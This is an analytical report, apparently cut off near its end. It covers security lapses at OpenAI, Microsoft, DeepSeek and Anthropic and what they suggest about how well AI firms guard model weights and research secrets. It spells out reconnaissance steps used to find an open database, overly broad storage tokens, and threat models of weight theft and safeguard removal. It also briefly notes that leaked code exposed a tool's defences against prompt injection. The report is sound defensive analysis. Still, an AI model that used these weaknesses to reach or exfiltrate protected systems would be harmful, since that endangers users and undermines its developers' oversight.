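# Data exposures and security lapses at AI companies as evidence of operational rigor

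## What a security lapse could reveal about an AI company

Companies that build large AI models hold customers' inputs, product source code, unpublished research and the trained models themselves, all of which other people want. Since 2023, some of the best-known companies have exposed data through ordinary errors, including a caching bug at OpenAI, an over-permissive storage link at Microsoft, an open database at DeepSeek and two publishing mistakes at Anthropic. Such errors happen throughout the software industry, but AI companies also hold assets whose loss could do severe or irreversible harm, and outsiders can rarely check how well the companies guard them. A small public lapse is often the only visible sign of a company's operational rigor, meaning how reliably it carries out routine protective work such as limiting access, checking releases and acting on alerts. How much to infer from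 a lapse depends on how small failures relate to large ones.

### What the companies guard

A leak of user data, which includes conversations, uploaded files, and account and payment details, mostly harms customers. Source code belongs to the company, and a leak of it can reveal more than the product it runs. The Indian Express, citing people familiar with OpenAI's practices, reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could see the technical details behind many of the company's projects.

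Those details belong to a third class, research secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American policy research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define these as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They estimate that better algorithms roughly triple effective compute each year, meaning that the same hardware can do about three times as much. Research secrets range in length from a sentence or two to tens of thousands of lines of code, and experts at the RAND workshop said that some of the most valuable could leak through an overheard phone call.

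A security lapse could also expose a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that make up the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) calls them the crown jewels of an AI organisation because rebuilding a leading model takes the training data, the algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. Running a copy takes only the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights, and enough computing to produce answers. RAND estimated at the time that this computing cost less than half a US cent for about 750 words.

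A developer may judge a model too dangerous for general sale and offer it only to a few vetted customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists user vetting and staged release to limited groups among the standard ways of managing risk. An intruder can get around these restrictions without copying the model by obtaining a secret, which in security means a password, key or token that gives whoever holds it access to a system.

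Research secrets, model weights, access to restricted models and signing keys are the higher-stakes assets. Signing keys are the cryptographic keys a company uses to prove that a piece of software or a login really comes from it.

### Who might want them, and why weights cannot be recalled

RAND sorts attackers by what they can spend on a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the same five classes.

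| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
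| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Curious outsiders mostly find what someone has left open, and some look for it in order to report it. Criminals want payment details and keys they can resell. Rival companies want research secrets or, failing that, to copy the model's behaviour. They can copy it through distillation, by collecting the model's outputs and training a different model on them. American security agencies said in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to US models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). States could want everything on the list, and only they can mount operations of the fourth and fifth class.

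A stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though they could sell it. Anyone who can run stolen model weights can use them immediately.

A company can change a leaked password, cancel a key or close an unauthorized user's account, but it cannot revoke a stolen copy of a model's weights. The thief can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it, correct it or switch it off, and can make more copies at almost no cost. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. People already remove safeguards from models whose weights are free to download. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation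 and can lack oversight*, that the safeguards on those models are "effectively meaningless". In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

A stolen model does less damage over time, because newer models surpass it. Research secrets also lose value. Some give an advantage for weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else has the same idea.

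### Exposure and breach

News reports often use "leak" and "breach" interchangeably, but the difference matters for what a lapse can show. An exposure is data left readable by people who should not see it, whether or not anyone took it, while a breach is confirmed access by an unauthorised person. Many exposures begin with a misconfiguration, meaning that somebody set up a system with the wrong access or other settings. Because the system still works, nothing fails visibly, and the data can stay exposed for a long time.

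The second definition depends heavily on the word "confirmed". A company that keeps no record of who opened a database cannot show that nobody did. When a company says "We have no evidence of access", it may have logs that show no access, or it may have no logs at all. Some exposures are therefore probably unconfirmed breaches.

An exposure is in one respect clearer evidence about a company's rigor than a breach, because it needs no attacker and so results entirely from the practices of the company or its supplier. A breach also depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. RAND points out that organisations that invest heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, have still suffered severe breaches. A break-in by a thousand specialists with a billion dollars is weak evidence of carelessness, while a break-in by a hobbyist using a key that an employee posted on a public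 page is much stronger evidence, even if he takes nothing of value.

### Two explanations

A lapse in one of a company's ordinary systems predicts larger failures if both arise from the same habits, incentives and staffing (the common-cause explanation). But if higher-stakes assets have their own teams and defences (the separate-controls explanation), the lapse carries little information about them.

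The case for a common cause starts with incentives, since a company in a hurry is likely to rush some of the work that matters. Five people familiar with the matter told The Indian Express that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with the company's leaders, and that some concluded management was more focused on keeping pace with competitors than on security. Will DePue, a researcher who had left the company, wrote of AI leaders in general: "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure." OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The critics' account is disputed, but the pressure they describe is not unique to OpenAI. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) say in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that competitive pressure and inconsistent practice across developers raise doubts about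 whether voluntary security commitments are enough.

RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal model weights includes wrong configuration, exposed credentials and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, alongside exotic methods such as reading the faint signals that hardware gives off. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which attacks on research secrets even the weakest class of attacker could carry out, and the answers also included misconfigurations and exposed credentials. RAND describes five security levels, one for each class of attacker, and each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. A company therefore cannot be at the third level unless multifactor logins, limited permissions and configuration checks work everywhere, whatever special equipment surrounds its weights.

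A lapse can also contribute directly to a larger loss, even if no shared habit caused both. Attacks usually chain several steps, and using a key exposed in a minor system may be the first.

A company can protect its model weights separately from its other systems. Weights run to terabytes, so unauthorised copying is easier to notice. Most people who use them never need to read the whole file, so a company can keep it on a few servers and let staff work through an interface that resists copying. RAND's third security level adds dedicated devices, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, and two independent layers of security. This follows the principle of defence in depth, in which each layer should still hold when another fails. A sensible company would also protect some assets more than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer could reasonably aim for the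 fourth level for its weights and only the second for its research secrets, and the blog or the help desk could reasonably come lower still. A lapse on the website is therefore compatible with very good protection of the weights, and might even reflect a correct choice about where to assign engineers.

The reasons for building such defences are clearer than how far companies have built them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft of its weights "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states, and to restrict access to its code and training environments. The promise takes effect if and when the developer sees evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting models from tampering, calls the implementation of RAND's recommendations incomplete.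 Once customers are using a model, its weights are also held in more than one place. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, describes serving as spread across rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites.

Both explanations predict many small lapses, so counting lapses cannot show which is right. If the common-cause explanation is right, companies with many small lapses should also lose higher-stakes assets more often. The same kinds of fault should appear in both the small lapses and the serious losses, and similar faults should recur after the company has fixed the first. If separate controls protect the higher-stakes assets, lapses should cluster in peripheral systems, intruders who get into the outer network should usually fail to reach the core, and the serious losses should come by other routes, such as a bribed employee or a state operation.

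The answer may differ by asset. Separate controls are most plausible for weights, which a company can keep in one place. They are least plausible for research secrets, which are held in people's heads and in the laptops, chat channels and shared documents where ordinary lapses happen. Access to a restricted model probably falls in between, because it depends on accounts and keys that the company must give to people outside.

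### How much a lapse should change the estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a public lapse suggests that a company guards its core assets badly. It is the probability of a lapse if the company guards them badly, divided by the probability of a lapse if it does not.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20% of companies guard their core assets badly (the base rate), and a public lapse occurs at 80% of those companies and 50% of the rest. A lapse is then 1.6 times as likely at a company that guards its core assets badly, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Out of 100 companies, 16 of the 20 that guard badly have a lapse, as do 40 of the 80 that guard well. So 16 of the 56 companies with a lapse, or about 29%, guard their core assets badly. The lapse raises the probability from 20% to 29%, which is a reason to ask questions but a poor basis for judging the company.

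The general rule is easiest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 1.6 gives 0.4, which is a probability of about 29%. If lapses occurred at 90% of the bad companies and 10% of the others, the ratio would be 9, which would raise the odds to 2.25 and the probability to about 69%. A regulator or customer who believed the probability was 69% would act quite differently from one who believed it was 29%.

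The result also depends on the base rate, which nobody knows. With a base rate of 50% instead of 20%, even the weak ratio of 1.6 gives about 62%. Repeated lapses strengthen the evidence, but only if they are independent. Five independent lapses at 1.6 each would multiply to more than 10, whereas five that all came from one badly chosen tool should count for little more than a single lapse.

Detection bias, which arises when people look for, find or publish some companies' lapses more than others', is harder to correct for. Researchers and reporters watch famous companies closely. If they look hard enough to find something at nearly every company, careful or careless, the ratio falls towards 1 and a lapse is almost no evidence of carelessness. A clean record is likewise no reassurance if nobody was looking, even though only 4 of the 44 companies without a lapse in the invented example (about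 9%) guard badly.

The question is therefore whether the true ratio is closer to 1.6 or to 9, and for which assets. The evidence includes companies' own accounts of their errors, outsiders' discoveries, press reports, systematic tests, and statistical studies of whether small faults predict large ones. A few losses of keys, weights or restricted models have also been traced, and there is some direct evidence about how companies protect their weights.

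## The 2023 ChatGPT caching bug, as OpenAI explained it

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their sidebars. OpenAI took the service offline, and on 24 March it published its account of what went wrong, titled *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in free software written by others and to a change it had made to its server a few hours earlier.

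### How one user's data reached another

Most large websites keep copies of recently used data in a cache, a fast temporary store, because querying the main database at every click would be slow. OpenAI's cache ran on Redis, a popular caching program, spread over several machines. The company's web server connected to Redis through redis-py, an open-source library (ready-made code that anyone may use and inspect).

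Opening a new connection to the cache takes time, so the library keeps a shared set of open connections, called a connection pool. A request takes a connection from the pool, sends a query, reads the reply and returns the connection for the next request, which may be for a different user.

OpenAI's server also worked asynchronously, handling other requests while it waited for a reply to one. Redis recommends this approach for programs that run many operations at once. The server can abandon an asynchronous request partway through, for instance when it has waited too long. Because the library matched replies to requests only by their order, an abandoned request could cause it to match later replies to the wrong requests.

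1. Ana opens ChatGPT, and the server borrows a connection and asks the cache for her chat titles.
2. The server cancels Ana's request after sending the question but before reading the reply.
3. The library puts the connection back in the pool, where Ana's titles arrive and wait unread.
4. Ben opens ChatGPT, and the server borrows the same connection and asks for his titles.
5. The server reads the first reply waiting on the connection, which is Ana's, and shows it to Ben.

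Ben's own titles are now the unread reply, and whoever uses the connection next may receive them.

A software developer with the username drago-balto had shown the same problem with a short script, posted on the library's public bug tracker in a report titled *Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023). The script stored the word "foo" under one name and "bar" under another. It requested "foo", cancelled the request after a thousandth of a second, then requested "bar" and received "foo". Next it sent a routine test message, to which Redis should reply "PONG", and the library reported a failure because the reply waiting was "bar". A last request for "foo" returned the "PONG". The connection stayed one reply behind for as long as the script used it.

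The failed test message shows why most of the mix-ups at OpenAI did not leak anything. The server expects a certain type of data in reply to each question. If Ben's request needs a list of titles and the waiting reply is a number, the code fails and Ben sees an error. If the waiting reply happens to be someone else's list of titles, the code detects no error and the server displays it to Ben. OpenAI wrote that most cases ended in a server error.

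### What leaked, and what the 1.2% covers

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI "inadvertently introduced a change" to its server that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave every connection a small chance of returning another user's data. It was 9 a.m. in Italy, and the nine hours that followed covered most of the European working day.

Users could see the titles of another active user's chats and possibly the first message of a new conversation. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could also see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and credit card type, last four digits and expiry date on the page for managing a subscription. Full card numbers did not leak. Some confirmation emails containing the card type and last four digits also went to the wrong people.

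OpenAI's only figure for the scale of the exposure was that the bug may have made payment-related information visible for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time that Monday. The figure excludes users of the free version. It also excludes exposed chat titles and first messages, for which OpenAI published no number. OpenAI believed the number of people whose details a stranger actually saw was "extremely low", since the stranger had to open a misdirected email or the subscription page during those hours. The true percentage could be slightly higher than 1.2%, because OpenAI thought a few emails might have gone astray before 20 March, though it had confirmed none. Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data* reported the figure as 1.2% of Plus subscribers, which is a larger group because it includes inactive subscribers.

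By the definitions used here, the leak of chat titles was a breach even though no attacker was involved, because users posted screenshots of the titles on Reddit. The bug also exposed payment details, and some of those exposures may have been breaches.

### The repairs, and a fix that was incomplete

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch, tested the fix, and strengthened its Redis cluster to reduce connection failures under extreme load. It searched its logs to make sure that messages were available only to the right user, and combined several data sources to identify the users to notify. It also improved its logging "to identify when this is happening", which suggests that the old logs could not do so reliably.

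The most important fix was a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. In the example, this check would stop the server from showing Ben the waiting titles, because they were Ana's. It works whatever caused the mix-up, including a bug in the library.

OpenAI wrote on 24 March that the bug "has now been fixed", but on the same day drago-balto reported that he could still reproduce it in version 4.5.3, then the library's newest release. The maintainers had fixed the fault for pipelines, which are batches of commands sent together, but he explained in *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open, in unsafe state* that single commands were still vulnerable.

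The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, known as CVE, therefore has two entries for essentially one fault, both dated 26 March 2023. GitLab's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) mentions ChatGPT by name and lists 4.3.6, 4.4.3 and 4.5.3 as the repaired versions, but notes that the repairs are probably incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023) covers single commands and gives the incomplete repair as the reason for the second entry. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 closed the gap. A service that had relied on the library's first fix would have stayed open to the same kind of leak until it installed one of those versions, unless it had an ownership check to catch the leak.

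The severity scores are a poor guide to what happened at OpenAI. OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) lists the first entry at 3.7 out of 10 (low), while INCIBE lists the second at 6.5 (medium). The low score partly reflects how hard the fault would be for an attacker to exploit, but ChatGPT leaked data without an attacker.

### Which fault was more telling

The library bug is almost no evidence about OpenAI's rigor, because every program that used the asynchronous client in the affected versions had the bug, however careful its owners were.

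OpenAI told Italian regulators that the bug had been unknown, but drago-balto had described it publicly on 17 March, the Friday before the leak. He presented it as a wider version of a fault already reported for one class of commands. An even earlier entry in the same tracker was titled *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*. But a large service depends on many libraries, and few companies would have spotted the report and acted on it over a weekend.

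The missing ownership check is better evidence, because the design was OpenAI's own. The company passed many users' private data through shared connections and had no safeguard to catch a mistake by the library. The check cannot have been very hard to build, since OpenAI had added it by the time it published its account four days after the leak. But programmers normally trust a mature library to return what they asked for, and the need for the check is more obvious in hindsight. Nobody has published figures on how many comparable services had one in early 2023. If few did, its absence would be weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with its rivals.

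OpenAI learned of the bug from a user. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, recorded in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) that the user reported the anomaly at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time. That was almost seven hours after the server change, and the leak continued for about two more hours. Since most mix-ups ended in server errors, the error count had probably been climbing since 1 a.m. OpenAI either wasn't watching the count or didn't connect it with the change.

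OpenAI told the Italian authority that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, and that it had launched ChatGPT Plus that February to deal with crashes caused by heavy use. Fast growth with few staff fits the common-cause explanation. But the cache held user information, and nothing in either account suggests that the bug could have reached model weights. The cache had a single layer of protection, and we can't tell from the incident how many layers protected OpenAI's weights.

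### The Italian fine and its annulment

Press reports of the leak led the Garante to open an inquiry, which soon grew to cover training data, privacy notices and children's access. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' personal data, and on 11 April it conditionally suspended the restriction. OpenAI responded with changes unrelated to the caching bug. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, it introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age-verification system within weeks.

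In November 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million. Only €320,000, about 2%, concerned the leak, and that was for failing to notify the authority. European law gives a company 72 hours to report a personal-data breach to the competent regulator. OpenAI had told the Irish regulator on 23 March 2023, within the deadline, and assumed that it would inform the others. The Italian authority replied that OpenAI had no Irish establishment yet and should have notified the regulator in every country with affected users, including Italy, which had potentially 440. It rated the violation low in gravity because few people were involved, the data were of an ordinary kind and OpenAI had acted quickly.

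On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), ruling at first instance, annulled the whole decision, including the fine. It ruled that the Italian authority no longer had the power to make the decision. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment on 15 February 2024, and the court held that the pending case should have moved there. The court did not examine OpenAI's other objections, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that these include the dispute over notification. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had reported the leak properly.

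### What a company's own account can show

OpenAI's post-mortem, like any good one, explained a mechanism that outsiders could not have worked out from screenshots. It was precise enough for other people to test, and drago-balto confirmed that it described the fault he had reported. There is also some evidence that OpenAI acted quickly. It told the Italian authority that it fixed the problem on the day it found it, and it published its explanation within the week.

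Candour is harder to judge, but there are signs of it here. Users had noticed the chat titles, but OpenAI itself disclosed that payment details had been exposed. It also admitted to the server change and said that some emails might have been misdirected earlier. But OpenAI blamed "a bug in an open-source library" in its opening sentence and mentioned the server change only at the end of the technical explanation. It also wrote that the bug "only appeared" in the version of the client for Redis clusters, although drago-balto's script had reproduced it with the ordinary client.

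Readers can identify the omissions in OpenAI's post only by comparing it with other records. The post did not mention that a user had raised the alarm or give the number of people affected. It also did not explain how OpenAI had tested the server change or why the ownership check was missing. These last two details would reveal the most about the company's routine practice.

The Garante's decision does not settle what happened either. The regulator described users' chats as visible, whereas OpenAI had mentioned only titles and possibly first messages. It attributed the incident to a configuration problem in the systems that distribute ChatGPT's traffic, with faulty code that duplicated some exchanges and sent them to other users' queues. Elsewhere in the decision, it called the cause a bug in an open-source library. These may be two descriptions of one fault, but parts of the published text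 are blacked out, and much of the evidence came from OpenAI anyway.

A single post-mortem also cannot show how typical a fault is, because companies choose which incidents to explain. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about a leak that its users were posting about on Reddit, but it did not publicly disclose a separate breach in the same year. Published accounts will therefore over-represent faults that customers can see. They can also make an open company look worse than a secretive one, because critics have more details to use against it.

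## Exposures that outsiders found at Microsoft, DeepSeek and Anthropic

Outsiders found exposures at Microsoft in 2023, at DeepSeek in January 2025 and twice at Anthropic in March 2026. All four resulted from ordinary configuration or packaging errors, and anyone who came across the data could read it without bypassing any security. When an outsider finds an exposure, the company can no longer choose whether to make it public. The outsider can describe what was open and how hard it was to find, but usually can't explain how the mistake happened or who else had seen the data.

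### A storage link at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI research division offered software and trained models for recognising images through a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The page had a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service. In June 2023 the cloud-security company Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private data in the same storage account.

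The link contained a shared access signature, or SAS token. Every Azure storage account has a master key that gives access to everything in it. To share files, the owner can use this key to sign a web address, and Azure serves the files to anyone who has the address, without asking for a password. Before signing, the owner chooses what the link covers (its scope), what the holder may do (the permission) and when it stops working (the expiry). On Microsoft's link, all three settings were far too permissive.

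| Setting | What sharing the models required | What the link granted |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model files | The whole storage account |
| Permission | Reading | Full control, including deleting and overwriting files |
| Expiry | A limited period, renewed if necessary | Until 6 October 2051 |

In its post about the incident, Microsoft (2023) recommended that links like this expire within an hour. This kind of token was therefore a poor choice for a link on a public page, which has to work whenever a reader arrives. Wiz suggested keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account. Even a link with all three settings wrong would then expose only files meant for the public.

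An administrator would have had trouble noticing the link, because the storage account's settings showed it as private. When someone creates a SAS token, their browser fetches the master key and signs the address on their own computer, so Azure keeps no list of the tokens. To cancel one, the owner has to replace the master key, which also disables every other link signed with it. Microsoft had designed the feature so that users could easily choose its most dangerous settings, which were then hard to see. The company said that the SAS feature had no vulnerability, which is true in the narrow sense that the link worked as its creator had set it.

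The private data included backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found that these backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 messages that 359 employees had sent on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

Because the link also allowed people to overwrite files, an attacker could have replaced the models with altered copies. The models were in a format that can contain program code, which a computer may run when it opens the file. Researchers who trusted Microsoft's page would then have run the attacker's code. Microsoft was giving the weights away, so nobody needed to steal them, but while the link worked, Microsoft could not guarantee that the files were its own. Wiz did not report that anyone had replaced them.

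### The renewal and the dismissed alert

A Microsoft researcher published the link on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it by 30 years. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it on 24 June, almost three years after it first appeared. Microsoft finished its internal investigation on 16 August, and both companies published their accounts on 18 September.

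The renewal is stronger evidence of poor operational rigor than the original mistake. In July 2020 the researcher may not have realised how much the link covered. By October 2021 the link had expired, so someone had to create a new one. That was a natural time to ask what the link gave access to and whether it should exist. Azure accepted the new expiry date because these tokens have no maximum lifetime, and there is no sign that anybody reviewed the change.

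Microsoft's own scans had also found this link. The company regularly scans the full history of all its public repositories for exposed secrets, but it said the finding "was incorrectly marked as a false positive". Microsoft said that it had fixed the underlying fault and that the system now reports all tokens with excessive access.

Microsoft did not say when the scan found the link, or whether a person or a program dismissed the finding. If the scan flagged the link in 2020, Microsoft had nearly three years to act, but if it flagged the link in June 2023, Microsoft had only days. An engineer who dismisses one alert has made a single error, whereas a faulty rule that dismisses a whole class of alerts hides other links too. Microsoft described a repair to the handling of all such tokens, which suggests a faulty rule.

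A dismissed alert is usually stronger evidence about operational rigor than a missing control, because a company without the control may not have thought of the risk. Microsoft had thought of it and had run a working scanner on the right repository, but it mishandled the result. Handling scan results is routine work, and if a company's lapses have a common cause, we would expect similar failures in its other routine work.

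There is some evidence that the problem was wider than one research page. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes SAS tokens with excessive access connected with PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows. Attackers could have used them to replace the program's installation files with malware. Both cases involved the same type of mistake with SAS tokens, though not necessarily the same team. Microsoft also has more than 200,000 employees, so it was likely to have more than one unsafe link.

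### How dangerous the Microsoft leak was

Wiz and Microsoft described the risk differently. The Wiz researcher Shir Tamari told TechTarget that "practically anyone" could have found and exploited the link. Microsoft said that the leak had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It described the exposed material as the workstation profiles of two former employees and their Teams messages with colleagues, but did not mention the passwords or keys that Wiz found.

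Both versions could be accurate if the passwords no longer worked. Companies normally close the accounts of people who leave, and Microsoft called the two people former employees. But they may still have been employed there for part of the three years, when their passwords might have given access to something. Microsoft didn't say whether it had tested the passwords or whether any had been valid earlier, so outsiders can't check the basis for its statement that no other services were at risk.

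Microsoft also did not say that nobody else had used the link. Azure records the use of a SAS token only if the owner has turned on logging for that storage account, which costs extra, and neither Microsoft nor Wiz has said whether the logs existed. Wiz's own access was a harmless breach by the strict definition used here, but it is not known whether a harmful one came before it.

The leak became public at an awkward time for Microsoft. Twelve days earlier, on 6 September, Microsoft (2023) had published the results of its investigation into the theft of a signing key, a separate and far more serious loss.

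### An open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek suddenly became famous for models that appeared to match OpenAI's at a much lower cost. Wiz then examined the parts of DeepSeek's systems that were visible from the internet. It said it found an open database "within minutes", which is believable because the steps it described are simple.

1. The researchers listed about 30 web addresses belonging to DeepSeek. Most were harmless, such as the chatbot itself and a page showing whether the service was working.
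2. They checked the addresses for open ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. Web pages normally use ports 80 and 443, but two of DeepSeek's addresses also accepted connections on 8123 and 9000.
3. Those ports led to a database running on ClickHouse, a free program that many companies use to store and search logs.
4. ClickHouse has a page on which users can type commands in an ordinary browser. The researchers opened it and asked for a list of the tables, and the database returned the list without requiring a password.

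One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, software keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. Because the database had no password, anyone who found it also had full control of it and could have altered or deleted the records. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured ClickHouse, an attacker might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. Wiz did not test that, because it limited itself to listing the database's contents.

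In Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says*, Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after Wiz alerted it. He also thought other people had probably found it, because it was so easy to find. That is reasonable but unconfirmed. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and the technical details come from Wiz.

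The log dates don't show how long the database had been open. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so the entries covered a little over three weeks at most. DeepSeek might have opened the database to the internet after the first entry, or opened it earlier and deleted older logs.

DeepSeek's error was more elementary than Microsoft's. Microsoft meant to share something and shared too much, through a feature whose risks are hard to see. DeepSeek had no reason to let outsiders into this database, and a password would have kept most of them out. Even the weakest class of attacker in RAND's table could have read the chats. One of the two addresses began with "dev", which programmers normally use to label a system for development and testing. If the label was accurate, DeepSeek was keeping real users' conversations on the kind of system where engineers tend to relax the rules.

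DeepSeek's sudden growth explains some of this, because a company that becomes world-famous in a few weeks has more users to protect than it planned for and far more people probing its systems. But setting a password takes minutes, and DeepSeek would have found the problem by scanning its own addresses as Wiz did. Fortune (2025) also reported Wiz's findings and gave no indication that DeepSeek had noticed the exposure itself.

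DeepSeek publishes the weights of its best-known models, so their theft was hardly a concern. The keys in the logs were potentially more valuable, but Wiz didn't say what they gave access to, so it is impossible to tell whether an attacker could have used the database to reach something more serious.

### Anthropic's unpublished files

*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article published on 26 March 2026, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files from Anthropic's website were open to the public. Anthropic ran its blog and research pages on an outside supplier's content management system, a program for writing and publishing web pages. The system kept published and unpublished files in one store that needed no login. The website showed only the published files, but anyone who knew how to send the store a request could list and download the rest.

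The system made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. This default is unsafe because forgetting one step exposes the file. As a hypothetical example, if staff uploaded 1,000 confidential files and remembered the setting 99% of the time, ten files would be public, and nothing on the website would look wrong. If files were private by default, the same forgetfulness would expose nothing confidential. It would leave a few public images missing from their pages, and someone would notice and fix the problem.

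Most of the files were leftovers from old blog posts, such as banners and logos, but there was also a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) describes the draft in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic had written that the model was well ahead of any other at cyberattack and defence, and that the company planned to offer it first to a small group of organisations so that they could strengthen their software. The files also included a document about a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

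Two researchers, Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the files separately, which suggests they were not especially hard to find. Fortune told Anthropic about the files on the Thursday it published its story, and Anthropic closed the store that day. Neither has said how long the store had been open.

Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that Claude and its other AI tools were not involved. It added that the drafts had nothing to do with its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Fortune's reporting doesn't contradict that. The incident fits the separate-controls explanation fairly well, since a company has no reason to keep blog drafts on the same systems as its model weights, and reading about Mythos in the draft didn't help anyone gain access to the model.

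"Human error" explains little, because people forget settings in every organisation. It is more useful to ask why one forgotten setting was enough to expose confidential drafts. The supplier chose the default, but Anthropic chose the supplier and decided to put the drafts in the supplier's system. A short review before anyone used the system for unannounced products would probably have found the problem.

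### The Claude Code source map

Five days later, on 31 March, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had published the source code of Claude Code, a program that software developers use to have Claude write and edit code on their own computers. Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a public registry of software packages. Like most companies, Anthropic compresses the code first, which removes the programmers' comments and replaces meaningful names with short ones. But the package for version 2.1.88 still included the source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original.

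Through the map, anyone could obtain about 1,900 files with more than 512,000 lines of code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, the map pointed to a downloadable archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. CodePawl (2026), in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map*, wrote instead that the 57-megabyte map itself contained the code. The difference matters a little, because a downloadable archive would mean Anthropic had made two mistakes, one in the package and one in its storage settings.

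*Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the release to 30 March, so the file was probably public for about a day or less before Shou announced it. Anthropic withdrew the package promptly, but by then developers had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub. More than 8,100 takedown requests followed, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some of them led GitHub to remove legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public, including one from a developer who had edited only a small part of it. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that the removals were unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix the problem.

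Anthropic could not get the code back. The leak did not include Claude's weights, and Anthropic said no credentials or sensitive customer data were exposed.

People disagreed about how much the leak mattered. InfoQ quoted a commenter who argued that anyone who wanted the code already had it, because every user's computer had a compressed version in which the instructions to the model were readable. CodePawl made a similar point. But the leaked original is much easier to understand, and it contained dozens of unreleased features that were finished or nearly finished. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) called it a free engineering education for competitors. Attackers could also see where the program defends itself against malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads.

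In a letter to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer called Claude a critical part of American national security operations and warned of losing an advantage if someone replicated it. The leak would help someone replicate the program around the model, but it would not help them much with Claude itself, because they would still need the weights or a comparable model of their own. Some of the code does qualify as a research secret in RAND's sense, because it includes methods for making a model work through long tasks, which are part of what makes AI systems useful.

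### What "human error" meant in this case

In a statement, Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nobody broke in, but unauthorised people read the code, so it was a breach by the definition used here.

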